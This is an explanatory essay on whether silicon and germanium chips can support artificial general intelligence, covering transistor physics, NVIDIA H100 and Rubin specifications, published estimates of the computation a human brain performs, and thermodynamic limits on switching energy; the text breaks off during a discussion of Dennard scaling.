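# Can silicon and germanium chips support artificial general intelligence?

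## What the claim says and what chips are made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of cognitive work a human can do. The leading attempts to build one run on silicon chips, which often contain some germanium. Some critics think these attempts will fail because the chips' material, switches, wiring or digital design is too limited to support a mind like a human one, or a better one.

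*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons people give for not fearing superintelligent machines, cites a 2022 poll of 97 AI researchers in which 22% said AGI will never happen. That figure covers all doubts about AGI, not just those about hardware, and the critics who do blame the hardware disagree about what is wrong with it. Judging between them requires a rough idea of how a chip works.

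### How a chip computes

Silicon and germanium are semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity better than glass but worse than metal. Manufacturers can adjust how well they conduct by adding traces of other elements, which is called doping. One foreign atom per hundred million is light doping, and one per ten thousand is heavy. Some additives supply extra electrons, which makes n-type material. Others make p-type material by leaving gaps where electrons would be, and these gaps move through the crystal like positive charges.

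A transistor is a switch built from such regions. Intel's *The Transistor, Explained* (2024) describes current entering at a source, crossing a channel and leaving at a drain. A gate sits on top of the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. The channel blocks the current unless a voltage on the gate attracts charge into the channel. Only charge moves, so the switch can open and close a billion times a second.

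Nearly all processors use complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) circuits, which pair a transistor that conducts when its gate voltage is high with one that conducts when it is low. One transistor in each pair is always off, so the circuit draws power mainly when it switches. *Transistors*, an overview from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, credits this power saving for the industry's move to CMOS from the 1980s on.

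Two transistors make a NOT gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Slightly larger groups make AND and OR gates, and by Intel's count a circuit that adds binary digits takes fewer than 30 transistors. In the fast memory inside a processor, six transistors wired in a loop hold one bit for as long as the power stays on. The cheaper main memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor connected to a single transistor. A processor combines a very large number of these circuits with others that control the order in which they work.

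Today's AI systems are neural networks, and most of their arithmetic consists of repeatedly multiplying an input by a stored number, called a weight, and adding the result to a running total. The multiplication and the addition each count as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating point is a way of storing a number as a few significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second, and it depends heavily on how many bits each number takes up. Longer formats are more precise but need more storage and computation. Epoch AI, a research group with data on over 180 AI chips, notes that developers have moved to shorter formats over time. A FLOP/s figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number format. Comparisons below usually use 16-bit numbers.

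### Germanium, silicon and the alloy

Bell Labs demonstrated the first transistor in 1947, and for six years every transistor was germanium. Germanium was much easier to work with than silicon and allowed higher frequencies. But according to the Computer History Museum's *1954*, germanium devices leaked current when they were supposed to be off, a serious problem for computer logic, and worked only between 0 and 70 °C. Silicon devices worked from −55 to 125 °C, but making them had to wait until a supplier could deliver pure enough silicon. Morris Tanenbaum made the first silicon transistor at Bell Labs in January 1954, and Texas Instruments had one on the market within months. The museum's *Switching to Silicon* recounts how Gordon Teal, head of research at Texas Instruments, showed the difference at a conference with a record player, which failed when its germanium transistors got hot but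 kept playing with silicon ones.

Most designers of computer logic preferred germanium until 1960, even though silicon tolerates heat better. Philip Seidenberg (1997), in *From Germanium to Silicon*, argues that the deciding factor was a film of silicon dioxide, which stabilises the surface of a silicon device. The film made possible the planar process, in which a factory builds circuits onto a flat wafer, and this process led to the integrated circuit. If Seidenberg is right, silicon replaced germanium, the faster material, largely because it suits manufacturing better.

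Germanium has since come back as an ingredient. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading-edge chips, has used a silicon-germanium alloy in the channels of its p-type transistors since its 5-nanometre generation, according to its *High Mobility Channel*. WikiChip cites an estimate that the channel is 37% germanium, and TSMC's figure of an 18% performance gain over equivalent silicon transistors. Arguments against silicon and arguments against germanium may therefore be about the same chip.

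### A reference chip

The NVIDIA H100 is a useful reference chip because its specifications are public and much AI work has run on it. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first built for drawing images that now does most neural-network arithmetic. It has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, the area of a square less than 3 centimetres on a side (NVIDIA, 2022). Its 528 "tensor cores", blocks specialised in multiplying and adding grids of numbers, do the main arithmetic. TSMC makes the chip on a process called 4N. SemiWiki's *TSMC N5 Process Technology* lists TSMC's N4 generation as a shrink of the 5-nanometre one, so the H100 probably contains germanium too.

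NVIDIA's specification table lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits for the H100, but this assumes "sparsity", meaning that a fixed share of the weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Without sparsity, the rate is half that, about 989 trillion, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page confirms. The chip draws up to 700 watts. Its memory holds 80 gigabytes and delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. At the dense (non-sparse) rate, a program that performs fewer than about 295 operations for each byte fetched from memory leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

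NVIDIA announced its current flagship, the Rubin GPU, in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors*, 2026), and it is now on sale.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 336 billion, on two pieces of silicon |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 4,000 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | up to 22 TB/s |
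| Power | up to 700 W | 1,800 to 2,300 W |

The Rubin figures are less certain than the H100 figures. Most come from a June 2026 NVIDIA datasheet that marks its values as preliminary, and the transistor count comes from NVIDIA's description of the architecture. NVIDIA's product page lists memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, while the datasheet lists 22. The datasheet's comparisons assume 1,800 watts of power, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial report of 2,300. At either wattage, Rubin uses roughly three times the H100's power. It does about four times the dense 16-bit arithmetic with about four times the transistors.

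### What counts as general, and as superhuman

Intelligence has no agreed definition. *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (James, 2020) adopts a well-known one from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." James then lists proposed tests for AGI: earning a university degree, holding down a job, passing for human in conversation, and making a cup of coffee.

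The coffee test differs from the degree test because it requires hands. James also imagines a robot footballer, which would need quick reactions and would have to carry its own power supply, so a 700-watt chip would be a real handicap. A critic who counts physical work as part of AGI sets a higher bar, and could be right that AGI is still missing even when a machine in a data centre outperforms people at all desk work. AGI here means cognitive work only, unless an author specifies otherwise.

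"Superhuman" can mean better than the best humans in one field or in all of them. Programs have been superhuman at chess for decades, but that is very weak evidence about whether a chip could be superhuman at everything.

### Four claims that go by one name

The claim that silicon cannot support AGI may mean that brains do something no chip can compute. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) argues this, tracing human intelligence to "non-computational processes." It appeals to possible quantum effects in the brain, an argument from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof, and evidence that brains work differently from digital computers. If this is right, more chips will never help. A machine on ordinary chips that did the full range of human cognitive work would refute this claim. Defenders could reply that the machine reaches the same results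 by another route, and they might be right. But they would then be making a claim about how brains work and would have given up the claim about what chips can do.

Some critics make a more modest objection. They accept that chips could support general intelligence in principle, but argue that evolution exploited particular properties of living tissue, and that getting the same results from a different material would take far more energy and hardware than anyone could supply. *Is Intelligence Substrate Dependent* (2026) identifies wiring as the obstacle, because an adult neuron has about 1,000 inputs and chips have too few layers of metal to bring that many wires to each gate. The same post predicts that people will build an AI that exceeds human intelligence before they fully understand the brain, so the wiring argument is presumably not meant to rule out AGI. In an essay excerpted in OODA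 Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2, complains more broadly that talk of AGI ignores the physical reality of computation.

A machine that does human work at a price people are willing to pay would refute the cost claim, so it matters which cost the critic means. An H100 at full power uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $1.68 at ten US cents each. A brain running on 20 watts uses about five cents' worth. The chip uses 35 times as much energy, but a thousand of them would still use less than $1,700 of electricity a day. This leaves out cooling and the large cost of the chips themselves, but it shows that a machine can use far more energy than a brain and still be affordable.

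Other people accept that machines could reach human level but deny that they could go much further. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the view that intelligence has a fundamental ceiling around where humans are. The hardware version of this claim is that chips will stop improving at about the point where they match us, which would be quite a coincidence and needs its own argument. The *Taxonomy* lists the end of Moore's law (the long-running growth in transistors per chip) as a reason superintelligence might be very far off, not as a reason it might be impossible, which seems right. A system clearly better than the best humans in every field would refute the ceiling claim, while a superhuman result in one field refutes it only for that field.

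Finally, the neuroscientist Christof Koch claims that an AI on a conventional chip, however intelligently it behaves, "will still not be conscious like a human brain", as Futurism quotes him. No performance by a machine could refute this, because Koch judges consciousness by the chip's physical structure and ignores behaviour. Refuting it would mean refuting the theory of consciousness behind it, presumably with evidence from human brains, since people can report what they experience.

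These claims do not form a single case against silicon. Koch's position allows for machines that behave intelligently, so it does not support the view that AGI is impossible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can't be Conscious" separately. The ceiling claim assumes that chips can reach human level, which the non-computability claim denies. The objection about cost may hold even if the one about what chips can compute fails.

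### Where a limit comes from

Each of these claims about ability is based on some limit on what chips can do, and how long that limit will last depends on its cause.

Some limits come from the material a chip is made of, such as germanium's leakage and its maximum operating temperature of 70 °C. Engineers overcame those limits by changing the material.

Other limits are specific to one type of switch. ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1945, had 18,000 vacuum tubes. Tubes failed daily, and by Intel's account the machine was down about half the time. Such failures ruled out a computer with a billion tubes, but not one with a billion switches of another type. Today's transistors have a similar limit, called the thermal switching limit. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs about 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. Replacing silicon with germanium doesn't change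 this limit, but a switch that works on a different principle might avoid it.

Other limits come from circuit design. Most computers keep processor and memory apart, so moving data between them takes time and energy. This is known as the von Neumann bottleneck, and a designer can address it with the same transistors on the same silicon. The shortage of metal layers for brain-like wiring is also mostly a design limit, since it applies to a chip that gives every connection its own wire.

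Only the laws of physics set limits that no engineer can remove. Under the Landauer limit, the standard example, erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. But the same laws apply to neurons and transistors, so they cannot by themselves explain why a brain would succeed where a chip fails. An argument that chips in particular fall short must depend on the material, the switch or the design, all of which people can change. Such changes may take a long time, as silicon has been the dominant material since the 1960s despite many attempts to replace it.

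### What the brain proves

A human brain runs on nearly 20 watts, by James's figure. It consists of ordinary atoms and works at body temperature. General intelligence at 20 watts therefore breaks no law of physics, and any argument that it must take megawatts in every possible machine is wrong. This assumes that the brain produces intelligence by physical means. Most of the hardware critics accept that assumption, but dualists, who think mind and matter are fundamentally distinct, do not.

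The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't prove that silicon can support it, just as spider silk shows that a very tough, light fibre is possible but not that you could spin one from sand. The case for chips needs a further premise, that intelligence is medium independent, meaning that any material with enough distinguishable states could carry out the process. Addition is medium independent, since beads, gears and transistors can all do it, but digestion is not, since even a perfect computer simulation of a stomach digests nothing. Cognitive work seems much more like addition, because its products are things like proofs and plans, and a proof is just as valid if a chip produces it. It is far less clear whether consciousness is more like addition or digestion. Even where the premise holds, it doesn't establish what resources a chip would need.

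The brain also doesn't show that anything smarter than a human is possible, on chips or otherwise. Over twenty years of growing up, a brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which a single H100 uses in seven months. That is remarkably little energy for so much learning, but it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn so efficiently.

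## How much computation a human mind needs

Whether chips are too weak to run a human-level mind depends on how much computation such a mind needs. Probably the most thorough estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

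The H100's dense 16-bit rate is almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so his central guess corresponds to about one chip and his outer limit to about a million. He also assumes that the machine has all the memory and memory bandwidth it needs, and this assumption matters a good deal.

### Counting spikes

Neurons signal each other with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which arrive at junctions called synapses. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane by an amount that depends on the strength, or weight, of the synapse. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires its own spike, which travels to other neurons.

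Carlsmith's main method is to count these arrivals and multiply by the arithmetic needed to reproduce each one.

| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

The FLOP per spike contributes as much to the spread as the other two factors together, and it is the hardest to estimate. Anatomists can roughly count synapses. Energy limits the firing rate. Lennie calculated in 2003 that if every neuron averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the neurons together would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. No such measurement determines the FLOP per spike, because it depends on which details of a synapse matter for thinking.

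The low figure of one FLOP comes from treating a spike as a single addition of the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage. The high figure includes the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP, plus a margin for unknowns. Carlsmith allows a similar amount for learning, up to 100 FLOP per spike, which makes little difference at this level of rounding. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

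A more serious worry is that spikes are the wrong thing to count. Carlsmith counts no computation for a synapse when no spike arrives, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. At a thousand steps per second and one FLOP per synapse per step, these updates require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Each neuron must also combine its inputs to determine when it fires, and models of this step vary enormously in how much computation they need. Eugene Izhikevich's simple model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's estimate, about 2 × 10¹⁰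 FLOP/s, which would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

That result is the best evidence for a very high figure, but it is limited. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network's size as an upper bound and think a smaller one might be enough. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may do less useful computation than the network can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't perform a supercomputer's tasks.

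He thinks 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is plausible and that the arguments for a lower figure are stronger than those for a higher one. He also warns that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists don't agree on how much detail a model of a neuron needs.

### Checks from vision, energy and communication

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scale up the computation that job requires. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, which signals the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec allowed 100 calculations for each detection of an edge or movement, and ten detections per second for each fibre, which gives 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether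 one compares neurons, weight or synapses, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

Newer models of the retina give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ when Carlsmith scales them up in the same way. Much of the gap from Moravec's estimate is probably because he asked what it takes to find edges and movement, while the newer models are built to reproduce the retina's actual spikes.

The visual cortex processes images further. An efficient image classifier running ten times a second needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, but nobody knows what share of the visual cortex does the same job. Carlsmith's guesses lead to a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he admits that the question of share may not make sense.

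The brain's energy use gives a rough ceiling on the computation needed to match it. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows a 20-watt brain to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A 20-watt computer at the same temperature that erased at least 8 bits per operation could do at most 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This ceiling isn't strict, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits. But a typical cortical spike releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit, so the brain seems to operate far from the Landauer limit. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked expected the true requirement to be far below the ceiling.

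The last method estimates computation from communication within the brain. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many signals per second pass along the brain's connections. It then converted this rate to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in a few existing computers, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The conversion is the weak point, since a brain may well do much less arithmetic per signal than a supercomputer. Carlsmith reports the figure but did not check it.

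### The pocket calculator

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for a low estimate. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, could run a mind as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann's at human speed. He assumes that people have had a few years to make such a mind efficient after learning how to build one.

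Byrnes lowers the spike-count estimate to 10¹³–10¹⁴ FLOP/s by using smaller inputs. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses over 10¹⁵, because the higher number seems to come from assuming that all neurons have as many synapses as the large ones in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second over 1, and one FLOP per spike over 100, partly because some of what synapses do looks like simple AND and OR logic.

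He then argues that even this estimate is too high, by analogy with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them, but that takes vastly more computation. Counting the arithmetic needed to imitate neurons is like counting the computation needed to simulate the calculator, when the task only requires the multiplication.

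The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz, and a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC. Yet in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could imitate it well enough to play the games. In a similar example from Carlsmith, someone who didn't understand NVIDIA's V100, an older GPU, might budget one FLOP for every transistor at every clock tick and conclude that the chip does 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually does about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

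Byrnes would reduce the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 for this reason, though he says he has no justification for that number. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative ceiling. The calculator example slightly favors this argument, because calculators are designed to multiply and we know that a short program underlies what they do. The main disagreement is over whether the brain has anything comparable. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could work out whatever fine-tuning evolution put into human intelligence, while others expect that there is a great deal of it.

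### How much a mind has to store

Byrnes also estimates that an adult brain has learned less than about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. He starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which he thinks would compress to about 100 gigabytes. He guesses that it holds a hundred times as much knowledge as any person, on subjects such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology, so a person would hold about 1 gigabyte of it. If about a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. Learning that much would mean permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems high if anything.

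Byrnes's estimate of 10 gigabytes works out at a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which sounds far too low. He explains this by suggesting that synapses do calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In June 2024 he raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes in memory and could read 10 gigabytes over 300 times a second.

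Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware, objected that the amount of stored information is the wrong measure, because compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. He thinks a machine that thinks efficiently would need something closer to the brain's full set of connections. Most possible connections between neurons don't exist, and GPUs handle such sparse networks badly because they are built for dense grids of numbers. Cannell estimates that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on GPUs and have to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes per second, about the bandwidth of 30 H100s.

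Storage would be a bigger problem. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Byrnes lists this among the more likely ways he could be wrong, and it is probably the best objection to the idea that one chip is enough. It is a much weaker objection to AGI on chips in general, because companies already run far more than 1,250 GPUs together, and many copies of the same mind could share one set of stored weights.

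### Much higher estimates

Some estimates are higher because they include more biological detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s as a network of spiking neurons, and 10⁴³ FLOP/s if the emulation tracked the random behaviour of single molecules. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Tim Dettmers arrived at 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2015 by including computation inside dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals.

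The molecular figures are like the simulated calculator example. Markram's estimate is more than fifty million times the number of bits the brain could erase per second with the energy it uses, so most of that arithmetic would presumably go into reproducing the physics of brain tissue. Such a figure matters for AGI only if thinking depends on the molecular detail and no simpler calculation can replace it, which is a claim about brain chemistry that needs its own evidence.

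In early 2023, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 300 H100s) for an AI at human parity, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high, and suspects the forecasters assumed no important improvements in algorithms. The only specific argument he found in the comments for such a high number was that evolution would surely have brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. He replies that a nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length just to move a spike from one place to another, without computing anything.

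In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) base an argument about cost on a high estimate of the computation a human mind needs. They accept that AGI is possible. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

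Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that running such an AI will cost less than $25 an hour for each human it replaces, the lowest probability they give any step. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less efficient than brains in both cost and energy. They expect chips to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. They also give a 46% chance that manufacturers could build enough chips and power plants. Doing so would be easy if AGI needed 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

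Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's hardware forecast has held up reasonably well. To improve a hundredfold in 15 years, chips would have to improve about 3.4-fold every four years. Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, dense 16-bit arithmetic per watt rose only 1.2- to 1.6-fold, depending on which power figure for Rubin is right. Shorter number formats may have brought larger gains, but on this measure the forecast was, if anything, too optimistic.

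The argument depends far more on the figure for the brain. Running 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes 25,000 Rubin chips, and their electricity alone would cost about $5,000 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, the electricity costs about five cents an hour. A budget of $25 an hour buys electricity for roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, just about enough for the Metaculus median, before paying for the chips. AI systems in 2026 do a good deal of skilled desk work for much less than $25 an hour, and nobody could sell that work at such prices if it took anything like 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The full range of human work might still take more computation than those systems use.

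Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for being wrong about this. They gave only an 80% probability that AGI needs an amount of computation within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction, so their range already included a requirement of 10¹⁶. Their conclusion also depends on more than hardware. If both chip-related steps were certain, their other eight probabilities would still multiply to only about 5%.

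### What the brain's figure can and cannot bound

The brain's computation, which people often treat as an upper bound on what AGI needs, is enough only if developers know how to organize it. Carlsmith compares using this bound to planning a bridge by studying an old one across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough for a new one, and a cleverer design might use fewer. But a builder who doesn't know how to put the bricks together may use a million and still not reach the other bank.

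The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much the design matters. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main reason.

So if the spike count captures everything that matters, it puts an upper limit on the computation the best program would need, but the first working program may need more. Byrnes's main worry about his own estimate is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will make up for it with scale. A critic could therefore be right that a particular kind of AI needs far more computation than a brain does, but the excess would come from how that AI is programmed.

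The figure isn't a lower bound either. Superhuman chess takes a network of probably fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Evolution never selected brains for chess and had little time to select them for science. No one knows how much less computation than the brain's would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has suggested that a superintelligence could fit a human-equivalent mind onto a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes found no written argument for this and doubts that the 286's 16 megabytes of memory could hold enough knowledge.

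### Running a mind and training one

All these figures are rates, in FLOP per second, for a mind that has already learned what it knows. Training is measured as a one-off total, in FLOP, and can take far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

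Raising a baby to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, an AI strategy researcher, that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of work. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, but he partly accepts the idea that a brain our size could benefit from millions of years of learning and people die long before that.

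A machine that could learn as a person does would need relatively little computation to train. Twenty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand H100s at full speed would complete in just over a week. By Cannell's figure, GPT-3 took about half that much computation to train, and it was far less capable than a 20-year-old. Matching the brain's lifetime total isn't enough without a learning method as good as the brain's.

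If Karnofsky's ratio is right, training would take a huge amount of computation, but the same amount could then run several hundred million copies of the finished system for a year. An argument that training takes too much computation therefore needs different numbers from an argument that running the system does, and either could be right without the other.

### The estimates in chips

The table covers only the chips needed to run a mind. Each chip count is the estimate divided by the H100's dense 16-bit peak rate or, in the last two rows, by its memory. Real programs achieve only part of the peak rate, so the actual number of chips would be higher.

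| Estimate | Amount | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second | 0.001 to 1 |
| Byrnes, conservative ceiling | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Carlsmith, spike count | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 0.01 to 100 |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10 to 300 |
| Metaculus median, 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 300 |
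| Every synapse updated each millisecond | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 100 to 1,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Energy ceiling, 8-bit operations | 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 900,000 |
| Beniaguev's neuron model, whole brain | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 2 million |
| Markram, molecular simulation | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s | 400 trillion |
| Byrnes, learned information | 10 to 100 GB | 1 to 2 |
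| One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 100 TB | 1,250 |

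## The least energy a silicon or germanium switch can use

At its peak rate, one H100 roughly matches Carlsmith's central guess for a human mind, but it uses 35 times as much power as a brain. How far chips can close this gap depends on how little energy a transistor can use each time it switches. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and chips use tens of thousands of times that much. Thermodynamics also limits how sharply a transistor can turn off, and chips reached that limit about twenty years ago.

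### What it costs to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit in 1961. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so erasing the bit lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, they must therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) calculates that one joule would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

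Cooling a chip lowers this minimum, but the refrigerator uses energy too. Even an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy as the colder chip saved on erasing bits, and real ones use more. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy at −269 °C. The energy needed for cooling cancels much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

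A switch that ran at exactly the Landauer limit would be useless. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and heat can push electrons over it. The chance of this happening is about e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. At the Landauer limit, the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, so the chance is one half and the stored bit is random.

Suppose each of the H100's 80 billion transistors has one chance to fail in every clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. With barriers of 40 kT, the chip would make about 600 errors a second. At 60 kT it would make one every nine days, and at 100 kT it would make practically none. Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, also gives 40 to 100 kT in MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), depending on how reliable the switch has to be. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation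 energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, but adds that neural networks tolerate some errors and could run below that minimum.

### Why a transistor never quite turns off

Heat also sets the thermal switching limit. A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier between source and drain, but the electrons' energies vary, and a few always have enough to cross. The number that cross falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, every 26 millivolts of extra barrier (kT divided by the electron's charge) cuts the current by a factor of e, about 2.7. A tenfold cut takes 26 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts.

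Real transistors need more, about 100 millivolts according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), partly because the gate controls the barrier imperfectly. Transistors once had threshold voltages (the gate voltage at which they turn on) of around 800 millivolts, and leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts would increase leakage about 100,000-fold. Any switch that raises and lowers a barrier against single electrons has the same problem, whatever it is made of. Nerve cells partly avoid it because the proteins that act as their switches carry several charges that move together. The National Research Council notes that nerve cells work easily at 100 millivolts.

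Electrons also leak by quantum tunnelling. An electron has a small chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and the chance rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. As manufacturers shrank transistors, the insulating layer under the gate became so thin that current passed through it. Cooling does little to prevent this, so engineers turned to insulators that work just as well when thicker.

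### The end of Dennard scaling

Leakage ended a convenient pattern in chip-making. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that if a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, power per unit of area stays constant. The energy a gate uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage each typically fell by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so the switching energy fell by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7.

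| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in the same area | 2× | 2× |
| Switching speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power in the same area | unchanged | 2× |

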